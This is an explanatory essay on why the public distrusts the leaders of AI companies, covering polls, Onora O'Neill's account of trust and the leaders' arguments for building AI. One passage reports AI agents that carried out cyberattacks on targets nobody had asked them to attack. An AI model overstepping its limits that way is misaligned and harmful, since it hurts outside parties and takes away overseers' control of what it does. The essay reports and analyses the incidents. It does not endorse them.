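# Public scepticism toward the leaders of AI companies, and whether it is warranted

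## The leaders, their companies and four kinds of doubt

A handful of executives run the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They promise medical cures and general prosperity, and several also warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Most of the public does not trust them. Whether that distrust is warranted depends on what people doubt. One person may think an executive is lying, while another thinks he is sincere but not competent enough for the job. Both will tell a pollster that they do not trust him, but evidence that supports one doubt may not support the other.

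### Who runs what

Five of the executives lead or speak for AI labs, meaning companies that train their own large AI models. Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella belong in the group because the labs depend on their companies for chips, computing power and money.

| Leader | Post in late 2026 | The company's part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Makes ChatGPT and the GPT models |
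| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Makes the Claude models |
| Demis Hassabis | Chairman of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company | Makes the Gemini models |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX, which owns the lab he founded as xAI | Makes the Grok models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models |
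| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Sells chips to the labs |
| Satya Nadella | Chairman and chief executive of Microsoft | Has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and rents it computing power |

Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 after its board removed him. He was still running the company on 1 December 2026, when *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) covered his appearance at an Amazon conference.

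Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since its founding in 2010, gave up the chief executive's title in August to work on strategy and on scientific uses of AI (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis remains DeepMind's best-known voice, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai are now more responsible than he is for how Google builds its models.

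SpaceX bought Musk's lab, xAI, in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk announced another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). Most of the relevant record dates from when the lab was called xAI.

These companies compete, but they also do business with one another. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, even though Musk has publicly criticised Claude. Musk therefore stands to earn money from a rival's growth. Staff also move between the labs. Nolan's list of Google's recent losses includes Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini who went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who went to Anthropic.

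### Trained, not programmed

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within a year. Engineers say they train such a model rather than program it, and much of the argument about the leaders depends on that difference.

An ordinary program, such as one that calculates wages, is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If it pays the wrong sum, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A language model has no such lines governing its behaviour. It is built around an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. Engineers give the formula some text with the next word hidden, and it produces a probability for every word that might come next. Suppose the hidden word is "Paris" and the formula gave it a probability of 2%. An automatic procedure then works out whether slightly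 raising or lowering each parameter would have increased that probability, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. The computers repeat this over a vast amount of text. In later rounds, people or other programs score the model's answers and actions, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The engineers choose the text, the general shape of the formula and the scoring method, but training sets the final values of the parameters, and nobody can read those values the way a programmer reads code. A company can know exactly how it trained a model and still not know what the model will do in a new situation. It can also get something it did not want, because training strengthens whatever scores well, and the score is only a stand-in for what the developers meant. Making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend is called alignment. Some of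 the leaders worry most about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### How fear of AI produced competitors

The founders of four of the five labs started them partly because they feared the technology they planned to build, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, though each company defines it a little differently.

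Hassabis founded DeepMind, the first of these companies, in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. By 2011, Legg was telling interviewers that he considered AI the century's greatest risk. Google bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI followed in December 2015, as a nonprofit with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Both said they were motivated partly by concern about AI safety. The founding announcement argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a "leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. An institution that wants to lead when AGI arrives has to build systems as capable as anyone else's, and that costs more than OpenAI's donors gave. They had pledged $1 billion but had given about $133 million by 2021. In 2019 Altman said that the lab might need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised, and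 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake. Microsoft put in its first $1 billion. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off the commercial boom that every other lab then joined. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that may weigh a stated mission against profit. The original nonprofit kept a 26% stake and the power to appoint the board.

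Anthropic split off from OpenAI in 2021. Huamani (2026) notes in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that its founders have presented it ever since as the more safety-minded lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of why a company would build something it fears. Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while "building it too fast is reckless". Anthropic's middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", was to show that a careful company could also succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety.

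Musk's path was similar. He left OpenAI's board in 2018, citing a possible conflict with AI work at his car company, Tesla, and founded xAI in 2023. That summer he called "politically correct" AI dangerous and promised a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative. Meta is the exception among the five. It was already a social media giant when it went into AI research, and Zuckerberg has always sounded more hopeful about the technology than most of his peers.

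In the other four cases, the reasoning looks much the same: somebody will build this, so it had better be us. Each founder could have been right about that and the result could still be bad, because every lab founded to keep the others in check also gives them another competitor to keep up with. This effect is usually called race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to cut precautions because others may get ahead.

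Huamani recorded that in September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of development and Altman, Musk and Hassabis voiced support, while Zuckerberg and Huang objected. It would therefore be out of date to describe these leaders only as champions of rapid development.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has spent much of her career on the difference between trust and trustworthiness, which debates like this one confuse. Trust is an attitude that one person has towards another, while trustworthiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, is a property of the person who is trusted. Either can exist without the other. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gives the examples of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and some parents who distrusted the measles vaccine, although it deserved their trust. She argues in the lecture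 that polls on trust yield no useful evidence about trustworthiness.

More trust is therefore a poor goal, and O'Neill called it "a stupid aim" in a 2013 talk (*What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*). She wants people to place and refuse trust well, which requires them to judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Asked whether they trust fishmongers, she says, sensible people would reply "To do what?" She would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a person could trust Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, on what AI can do for biology and still doubt his view that AGI is close.

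Her lecture on auditors adds two cautions that apply to AI companies. Untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy, so the absence of visible wrongdoing is weak evidence that someone can be trusted. And commentators are lazy when they treat one scandal, such as that of Enron's auditors, as proof about a whole profession. By that standard, a lie told by one AI executive is little evidence about the others.

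The leaders also cannot settle the matter by proving that their systems are safe, at least for now. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill observes that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need trust. People have to decide whom to rely on because every guarantee is incomplete.

### Four doubts

O'Neill lists competence, honesty and reliability in her talk. She adds motivation in her lecture on auditors, and all four are needed here. Motives often matter little in daily life. Bus passengers do not ask whether the driver cares about them, as long as he can drive and turns up. Motives matter more when someone has wide discretion in situations that no rule covers, as people running an AI lab do.

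Doubts about *motives* concern whether a leader wants what he says he wants or is after money, power or a place in history. Nobody can observe motives directly, so the best evidence comes from choices that require a sacrifice. O'Neill's example is the shop where she buys her socks, which takes them back without asking questions. This makes the shop vulnerable to her, which gives her a reason to believe it. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would not make the sacrifice.

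Doubts about *honesty* concern whether leaders say what they believe and tell people what they need to know. A failed forecast is not a lie if the forecaster believed it. Showing dishonesty requires comparing what a person said in public with what he knew or said in private at the time, so documents and accounts from former colleagues are better evidence than outcomes.

Doubts about *understanding* concern whether a leader knows what the company's systems can do, why they do it and what will come next. Tests, accidents and past predictions are evidence on this question, but the leader's sincerity and good will are not.

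*Reliability* is whether a leader does what he said he would do. This is the easiest of the four to check, provided that the promise was specific enough to tell whether he kept it.

A single event can give people reasons both to trust and to doubt a leader. In his September essay, Amodei discusses a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and volunteers that similar, though less severe, incidents had happened at Anthropic. The admission is evidence of his honesty, but the incidents count against his company's control of its own systems. There is no sensible way to combine the two into one answer to "Do you trust him?"

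The doubts are also hard to tell apart because one failure can have several causes. If a lab drops a safety promise, its leader may never have meant to keep it (dishonesty), or may have meant to but given way when a rival released something better (unreliability). He may have promised a test that turned out to be beyond the science of the day, which is a failure of understanding. Or he may have preferred the revenue. Outsiders would see the same broken promise in each case, but the causes call for different remedies. Binding rules would help a leader who gives way under pressure but do little for one who does not know what to test for.

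### Visionary and reckless

Admirers call these executives visionary and critics call them reckless, and both can be right. "Visionary" describes how early and accurately a person sees what is coming, while "reckless" describes how he acts on a danger he knows about. In ordinary speech, and roughly in law, recklessness requires some foresight. A captain who sails into a storm he had no way to expect is unlucky, but he is reckless if he predicted it to the hour and sailed anyway, with passengers aboard and no good reason. The accuracy of his forecast makes him more culpable.

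The leaders who have warned most clearly about AI are also the most open to the charge of recklessness, because they cannot say they did not know the dangers. Within a few months, Altman made remarks that could support calling him either reckless or far-sighted. Huamani quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". In December, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing that humanity knows of in the universe. If those models turn out as he says, he will have shown foresight. Whether OpenAI took enough care in building them will still depend on what the company knew about the dangers, what precautions it took and what it could have done instead.

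## What surveys show about public trust in AI leaders

Across surveys, most Americans say they do not trust the people who run technology companies. The results are much less consistent on which leaders people distrust most and how much of the distrust has to do with AI, partly because pollsters have asked different groups different questions.

### Tech leaders, politicians and other bosses

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, regularly asks people how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". In *Key finding*, Ludwig (2026) reported for Pew that 33% of US adults had confidence in technology company leaders in November 2026, less than in the other groups. *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026) reports that 4% had a great deal of confidence, 29% a fair amount, 45% little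 and 22% none. Pew surveyed 3,525 adults between 16 and 23 November and asked a random half of them, 1,754 people, about tech leaders, which gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2.6 percentage points.

Tech leaders tied with elected officials for last place, with 32% of adults having at least a fair amount of confidence in each group. Three-quarters of adults had that much confidence in the military, 71% in police officers, 56% in religious leaders, 52% in journalists and 38% in business leaders.

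The five-point gap between tech leaders and business leaders is small. Pew asked about them in separate halves of the sample, so each figure has its own sampling error, and the gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Confidence in business leaders has also been low for years. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026) puts it at 41% in 2016, 48% in April 2020 and 36% in October 2025. Much of the distrust in the November survey may therefore be ordinary distrust of people who run big companies, with a little extra for technology. The question also did not mention AI, so respondents could have been thinking of the head of Apple or Amazon.

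### Nine leaders and two possible answers

In August 2026, the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a poll on trust in individual executives. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 34, with 1,088 respondents according to Euronews (2026). *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", which respondents answered with "trust" or "don't trust" for each of nine executives.

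The table shows the results from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) beside figures from a second survey. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies they had heard of.

| Leader | Company | Young adults who trust him on AI | Voters who had heard of the company |
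|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | at least 92% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 74% |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 30% | 15% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | at least 92% |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | between 26% and 29% | 54% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% | 96% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 47% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | – |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | – |

Palantir, whose leaders came last, supplies software to the Pentagon and to US immigration authorities. Hassabis was not on the list.

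For every leader whose "don't trust" share Wilkins reports, such as Altman with 69%, the "trust" and "don't trust" shares add up to exactly 100%, so respondents apparently could not answer "don't know". Someone who has never heard of Amodei and has to choose will probably pick "don't trust", which is a sensible answer about a stranger but not an opinion of Amodei.

Polls that let people decline to judge give quite different results. For the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 for their opinion of two of the leaders. The sponsor is an advocacy group critical of big technology companies, but the question was neutral. Altman was viewed favourably by 26% and unfavourably by 30%, while 44% had no opinion. If those with no opinion had been forced to choose and had all chosen "unfavourable", his score would have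 been 26%, not far from his 31% among young adults. In YouGov's ratings from spring 2026, only 46% of Americans had heard of Altman, compared with 68% for China's president, Xi Jinping.

The problem is worse for Amodei. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives Morning Consult's figures on whether Americans trust AI brands "to do the right thing". In March and April 2026, 73% had no opinion of Anthropic, 17% trusted it at least somewhat and 9% did not, while 32% trusted OpenAI and 23% did not. Axios reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands. Harris normally has people rate only companies they know.

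Amodei's low score is weak evidence that people who know of him trust him less than Altman. This does not mean they trust him more, because a company's reputation is not the same as its leader's, and 18-to-34-year-olds may differ from everyone else. Name recognition also does not seem to fully explain the scores in the table, since nearly everyone has heard of Google and Pichai still got only 26%, although he is much less famous than his company.

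Unfamiliarity cannot explain the distrust of Zuckerberg and Musk. In the Tech Oversight Project's poll, only 18% had no opinion of Zuckerberg, while 49% had an unfavourable one and 34% a favourable one. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported Pew figures showing that two-thirds of adults had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg and 54% of Musk. But people knew Zuckerberg from Facebook, and Musk was then working for President Trump, so neither man's ratings mainly reflect how he runs an AI lab.

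### Leaders, companies and the technology

On 6 May 2026, Morning Consult also asked 1,048 adults which of a list of statements about US AI companies they agreed with. Just 12% agreed that the companies' leaders "are generally credible and trustworthy", the lowest share for any of the 16 positive statements, but only 28% agreed that the companies "are run by people who are not trustworthy". At least 60% endorsed neither statement. Morning Consult's 28% and Pew's 67% with little or no confidence are both fair measurements of the American public in 2026, but Pew's figure includes everyone who leans towards doubt when a pollster asks, not only people willing to call the leaders untrustworthy.

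People answer questions about AI companies much as they answer questions about the companies' leaders. For its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59% said not too much or none. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, another advocacy group, found that 70% distrusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety", while 12% trusted them to do so. This is one of the few questions that specify what the companies are to be trusted with, and safety is the subject on which their leaders have made the most promises.

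Many other institutions score no better, though. Morning Consult asked whether various groups could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share who said no from the share who said yes. AI companies scored −14, which was worse than banks (−7) and schools and universities (−3), but better than large tech companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Only respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% who felt that way about the companies.

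Most people still want the government to act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 68% of the 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. People can doubt that officials will regulate AI well and still want them to do it, especially if they also doubt the companies.

In May, 36% of Morning Consult's respondents did not trust AI itself at all, up from 27% the previous August. Distrust of AI and distrust of its makers probably increase each other, but they are different attitudes. A person may find a chatbot's answers reliable and still think its maker is reckless.

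### How opinion has changed, and who holds it

In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, which SSRS summarises, 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

Trust in the companies has moved much less. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in them in both August 2024 and February 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. In the same survey, 39% believed that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier and close to the 40% of 2023. This cooling mostly reversed an earlier improvement, and trust in AI companies was already low, so it had little room to fall in 2026.

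Young adults are the exception. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a single year among adults aged 18 to 29, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. This is a reason not to treat the CNBC poll as representative of all adults. In Morning Consult's survey, 48% of those aged 65 or over did not trust AI at all, roughly double the rate among millennials. Yet in Annenberg's survey, only 30% of that age group expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 47% of those under 30. Older people may be less worried about AI's effects because many are retired and have no job to lose to it.

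Trust in AI companies also varies with income. On Morning Consult's measure of trust to use AI responsibly, they scored +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning less than $50,000.

In the Demand Progress poll, 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusted the companies on safety. Which party's views are worsening faster depends on the measure. Gallup recorded the largest drop among Republicans, from 41% to 35% in a year, while Morning Consult found that Democrats' trust in AI brands had fallen most since October 2025. Axios reports that Republicans scored OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Altman ran the company throughout, but the White House changed hands in between, and President Trump embraced the industry. For Anthropic, which had clashed with his administration over military uses of its models,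 the gap was one point. People seem to judge these companies partly by which political side they appear to be on.

### What the experts think

AI experts are far more hopeful about the technology than the public is. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the general public. A leader of an AI company might take this gap as evidence that people distrust AI because they do not understand it.

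But people can be hopeful about AI without trusting the companies that develop it. More than half of the experts in Pew's study also had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%. Ignorance may explain some of the public's pessimism about AI, but it is a poor explanation for distrust that experts largely share.

### Outside the United States

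British opinion resembles American opinion. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons had a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, found that 38% of adults thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought it brought more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were equal.

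Trust is higher in much of the rest of the world. Morning Consult compared trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries, again subtracting the share of people who distrust it from the share who trust it. The score was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Between April 2025 and April 2026, it fell in the United States, Canada and Australia and rose in the other 12 countries for which Morning Consult published the change. Because people in all these countries were judging a product from the same company under the same chief executive, the gap between Nigeria and Canada must come largely from other factors, such as what people use ChatGPT for, what they hope to gain from it or how far they trust companies in general.

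China was not among the 28 countries, and good polling there on the people who run AI companies is hard to find, so the nearest evidence is about trust in the technology. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) describe earlier, nationally representative research that found "vigilant trust", meaning favourable expectations of AI and a steady awareness of its risks. In their own survey of 934 people in December 2025, those who used AI more often and knew more about it also trusted it more. Respondents came from an online panel, were 29 years old on average and mostly had degrees, so they do not represent China as a whole. In interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school, the accountability of institutions came up as a separate consideration from the quality of the AI.

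### Using AI without trusting its makers

AI use has grown despite low trust. In Pew's February survey, 49% of US adults said they used AI chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024 who said they had ever used one. Morning Consult found that use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, while average trust in AI brands peaked in October 2025 and then declined. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that more people were using AI and more of them saw harm in it.

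The leaders would be partly right to argue that what people do is better evidence than what they tell pollsters. In Pew's survey, 42% of chatbot users ask for medical advice, and presumably they expect the answers to be worth having. But using a product requires confidence only that it will do the task at hand, and people also use products because their employer requires it or because everyone else does. They can do so without believing that the company would hold back a dangerous model even if doing so hurt its business.

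Heavy users have a better opinion of AI than other people. In Annenberg's survey, 29% of them thought AI would be good for the country and 29% thought it would be bad. Among people who had not used it in the past month, 9% thought it would be good and 54% bad. Still, 63% of the heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 69% expected it to harm privacy. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy professor, and his colleagues found in a British study published by King's College London that "even the people who use it most are ambivalent". He said that companies often assume the people most familiar with a technology will like it most.

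### Why people distrust the leaders

There is little evidence about what causes people to trust or distrust AI leaders. Most of it comes from polls that ask people whether they agree with a statement, and someone who already dislikes a company may agree with any criticism of it. To find causes, researchers would have to show randomly chosen people a fact, such as a broken safety promise, and compare their trust with that of people who had not seen it.

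The statements in Morning Consult's survey address some of the four doubts about motives, honesty, understanding and reliability more directly than others. On honesty, 33% of respondents agreed that AI companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk, and only 13% agreed that they are upfront about the limits and dangers of their products. On motives, 31% agreed that the companies put profit ahead of the public good, and 13% agreed that they sincerely want to limit harm. The survey gives less evidence of doubts about competence. Almost a quarter agreed that the companies are innovative and their technology impressive, but no statement covered whether the leaders understand the systems they sell.

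The most common complaints were that people had used the companies' products to spread misinformation or fakes (about 39% agreed) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). Only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilisation, a danger that several of the leaders have themselves warned about.

Some of the distrust predates the AI boom. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, four years before ChatGPT, about half of Americans believed that tech leaders cared about people like them little or none of the time, and 55% said that these leaders rarely or never admitted mistakes and took responsibility for them. Altman and Amodei were almost unknown to the public then, and seem to have inherited other tech leaders' reputation.

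More recent events may have added to public distrust. Laughlin notes that trust in AI brands began to fall in late 2025, during a series of bad news stories about layoffs, chatbots and mental health, and deepfakes. Axios attributes some of the public's apprehension to executives' predictions of job losses. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on timing and judgement. If Axios is right, leaders may lose trust by warning honestly about job losses.

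### Protest and violence

Campaign groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI have also demonstrated outside the labs' offices, and in April 2026 attackers targeted Altman's home. These were the acts of a few people and don't show what most critics of the companies think or would condone. Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is far more widespread. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of adults who opposed new ones in their own area rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026. Their reasons may include electricity bills and noise as well as distrust of the companies.

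### What opinion is evidence of

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) reports how Americans answered that question in a November 2026 poll. The words "in general" leave out what the leaders are being trusted to do, which O'Neill's sensible customers would ask even about a fishmonger. A bigger problem is that "the leaders" groups together men whose records differ.

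O'Neill's view that polls provide no useful evidence of trustworthiness is perhaps a little too strict. People who use a chatbot every day know something about whether it works and whether the company's advertising was true. But they can't learn from using it whether the company tested the model properly before releasing it, or what its chief executive told his board. On those matters, surveys mostly record impressions formed from the news, party politics and earlier dealings with other technology companies, and surveying more people does not make those impressions better informed. In March 2026, half of American voters had not heard of Anthropic.

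The polls show that the public lacks confidence in the leaders of AI companies, which matters even if the leaders deserve that confidence. They are making decisions that they describe as momentous for everyone, and 63% of adults in Pew's February survey thought AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% thought too slowly.

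## The case for trusting the people who build AI

The leaders of AI companies have given a serious answer, in long essays, interviews and posts, to people who think they are moving too fast. They argue that the world is better off with them building AI than it would be if they stopped, though they seldom ask for trust outright. They say that AI will save lives, that somebody else would build it anyway, that democracies must not fall behind dictatorships, and that a company that sells unsafe AI will lose customers and lawsuits. Different leaders emphasize different arguments, and one can be wrong even if the others are right.

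### The cost of delay

Amodei started out as a biologist, and medicine is central to his case. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He had explained the medical reasoning in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Over the past century, he said, medicine has mostly beaten viruses and bacteria, which is relatively easy because the body only has to repel an invader. Cancer, Alzheimer's and depression are failures of a whole system, and he hopes AI can work out how those systems fail.

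In a broader version of this argument, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*). They credit electricity and related technologies with much of the increase in average lifespan, about 23 years, by the end of the century. Hassabis can point to his own Nobel-winning work on proteins.

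If these hopes are even half right, developing AI slowly will harm people. If a cure is delayed by a year, for example, some people will die during that year whom it could have saved.

But a delay might also prevent deaths. Suppose AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, and slowing its development for a year would postpone that benefit by a year. Twenty million is 0.25% of the world's eight billion people. If the extra year of care lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused. People who think the risk is negligible would reject the delay. Amodei thinks the risk is larger than that, and he wrote in September that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce it.

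Slower progress in AI might not delay cures by anything close to a full year, either. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei told a conference in September that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value it could already provide. Drugs also take time to approve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and that he expects large numbers of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm it. He therefore wants faster rules for medicine, along with stricter ones for AI. His position is consistent, but it means that some of the lives lost to delay depend on drug regulators, not on how fast Anthropic trains its next model.

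Other critics object to the assumption that things will go well. When Altman published an optimistic essay in 2025, the blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked him for sharing his thoughts but complained that he was reassuring people when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman has since moved somewhat closer to his critics' view. He and Pachocki write that a good future "will not happen automatically", and they want an international body that could slow the most advanced work when necessary.

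The benefits of AI are a reason to want it, but they don't establish that OpenAI or Anthropic in particular should build it. To argue that, the companies' leaders need to make a claim about what everyone else would do.

### Somebody will build it anyway

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit to make sure the technology belonged to the world, and said the project would of course "aggressively support all regulation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. That November, in an email OpenAI has published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the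 board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

Amodei still held the same basic view a decade later. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". If this is right, a careful person who stays out would change who builds the system but hardly delay it.

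Some invented numbers show how the argument works and where it can fail. Suppose that if you stay out, there is a 90% chance that another lab builds the system, and a 20% risk of disaster if it does. If you join, somebody will certainly build it. There is a 30% chance that you build it first, with a 10% risk of disaster, and a 70% chance that a rival does.

| What happens | Calculation | Total risk of disaster |
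|---|---|---|
| You stay out | 0.9 × 20% | 18% |
| You join, and rivals carry on as before | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% | 17% |
| You join, and rivals cut corners to keep up | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 22% | 18.4% |
| You join, and rivals copy your precautions | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 18% | 15.6% |

Joining makes the world slightly safer if your rivals ignore you and slightly more dangerous if you push their risk up to 22%. The break-even point is about 21.4%, so on these numbers a company twice as safe as its rivals still does net harm if its presence makes them more than about 7% more dangerous. The argument therefore depends on how much one more competitor speeds up the race, which can divide even people who share all the other assumptions.

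The argument also depends on the 90% chance that someone else would build the system anyway. If that chance were below 85%, joining would increase the total risk even if rivals did not react. In 2015 it was unclear whether the chance was that high. With five large labs at work, it is now close to 100%, and rivals' risk could rise to about 24% before joining did net harm. The argument is therefore stronger today than when OpenAI's founders first used it, partly because they and others acted on it.

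The 10% figure deserves the most suspicion, because every founder supplies his own and they can't all be more careful than the rest. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI had claimed it would build AI the right way, but that he and his co-founders did not feel its leaders took this seriously, so they left to do it themselves. OpenAI's founders did not fully trust one another either. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that the company structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator too.

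### The race to the top

Amodei answers that a careful company also changes how its rivals behave, as in the bottom row of the table. The fullest account is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. He argues that rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that they are forced to match a responsible company because talented people prefer to work for one. He adds that detailed public analyses of risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

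There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's word. In 2023 Anthropic published rules on which dangers it would test for and how it would respond if it found them, and he says the other companies followed within months. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's voluntary practice seems to have helped bring about binding rules for its competitors.

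Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". He believes this had real commercial consequences. If so, the delay is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere about safety, because it gave up revenue to act on its concerns. But the delay did not prevent a race, which began after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That supports the claim that if one company holds back, another will build the technology anyway. It also shows how much a lab founded for safety can speed up everyone else, since OpenAI was founded for safety too.

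In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It explained that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Rivals had followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, but this race to the top had not made it confident enough to stop by itself.

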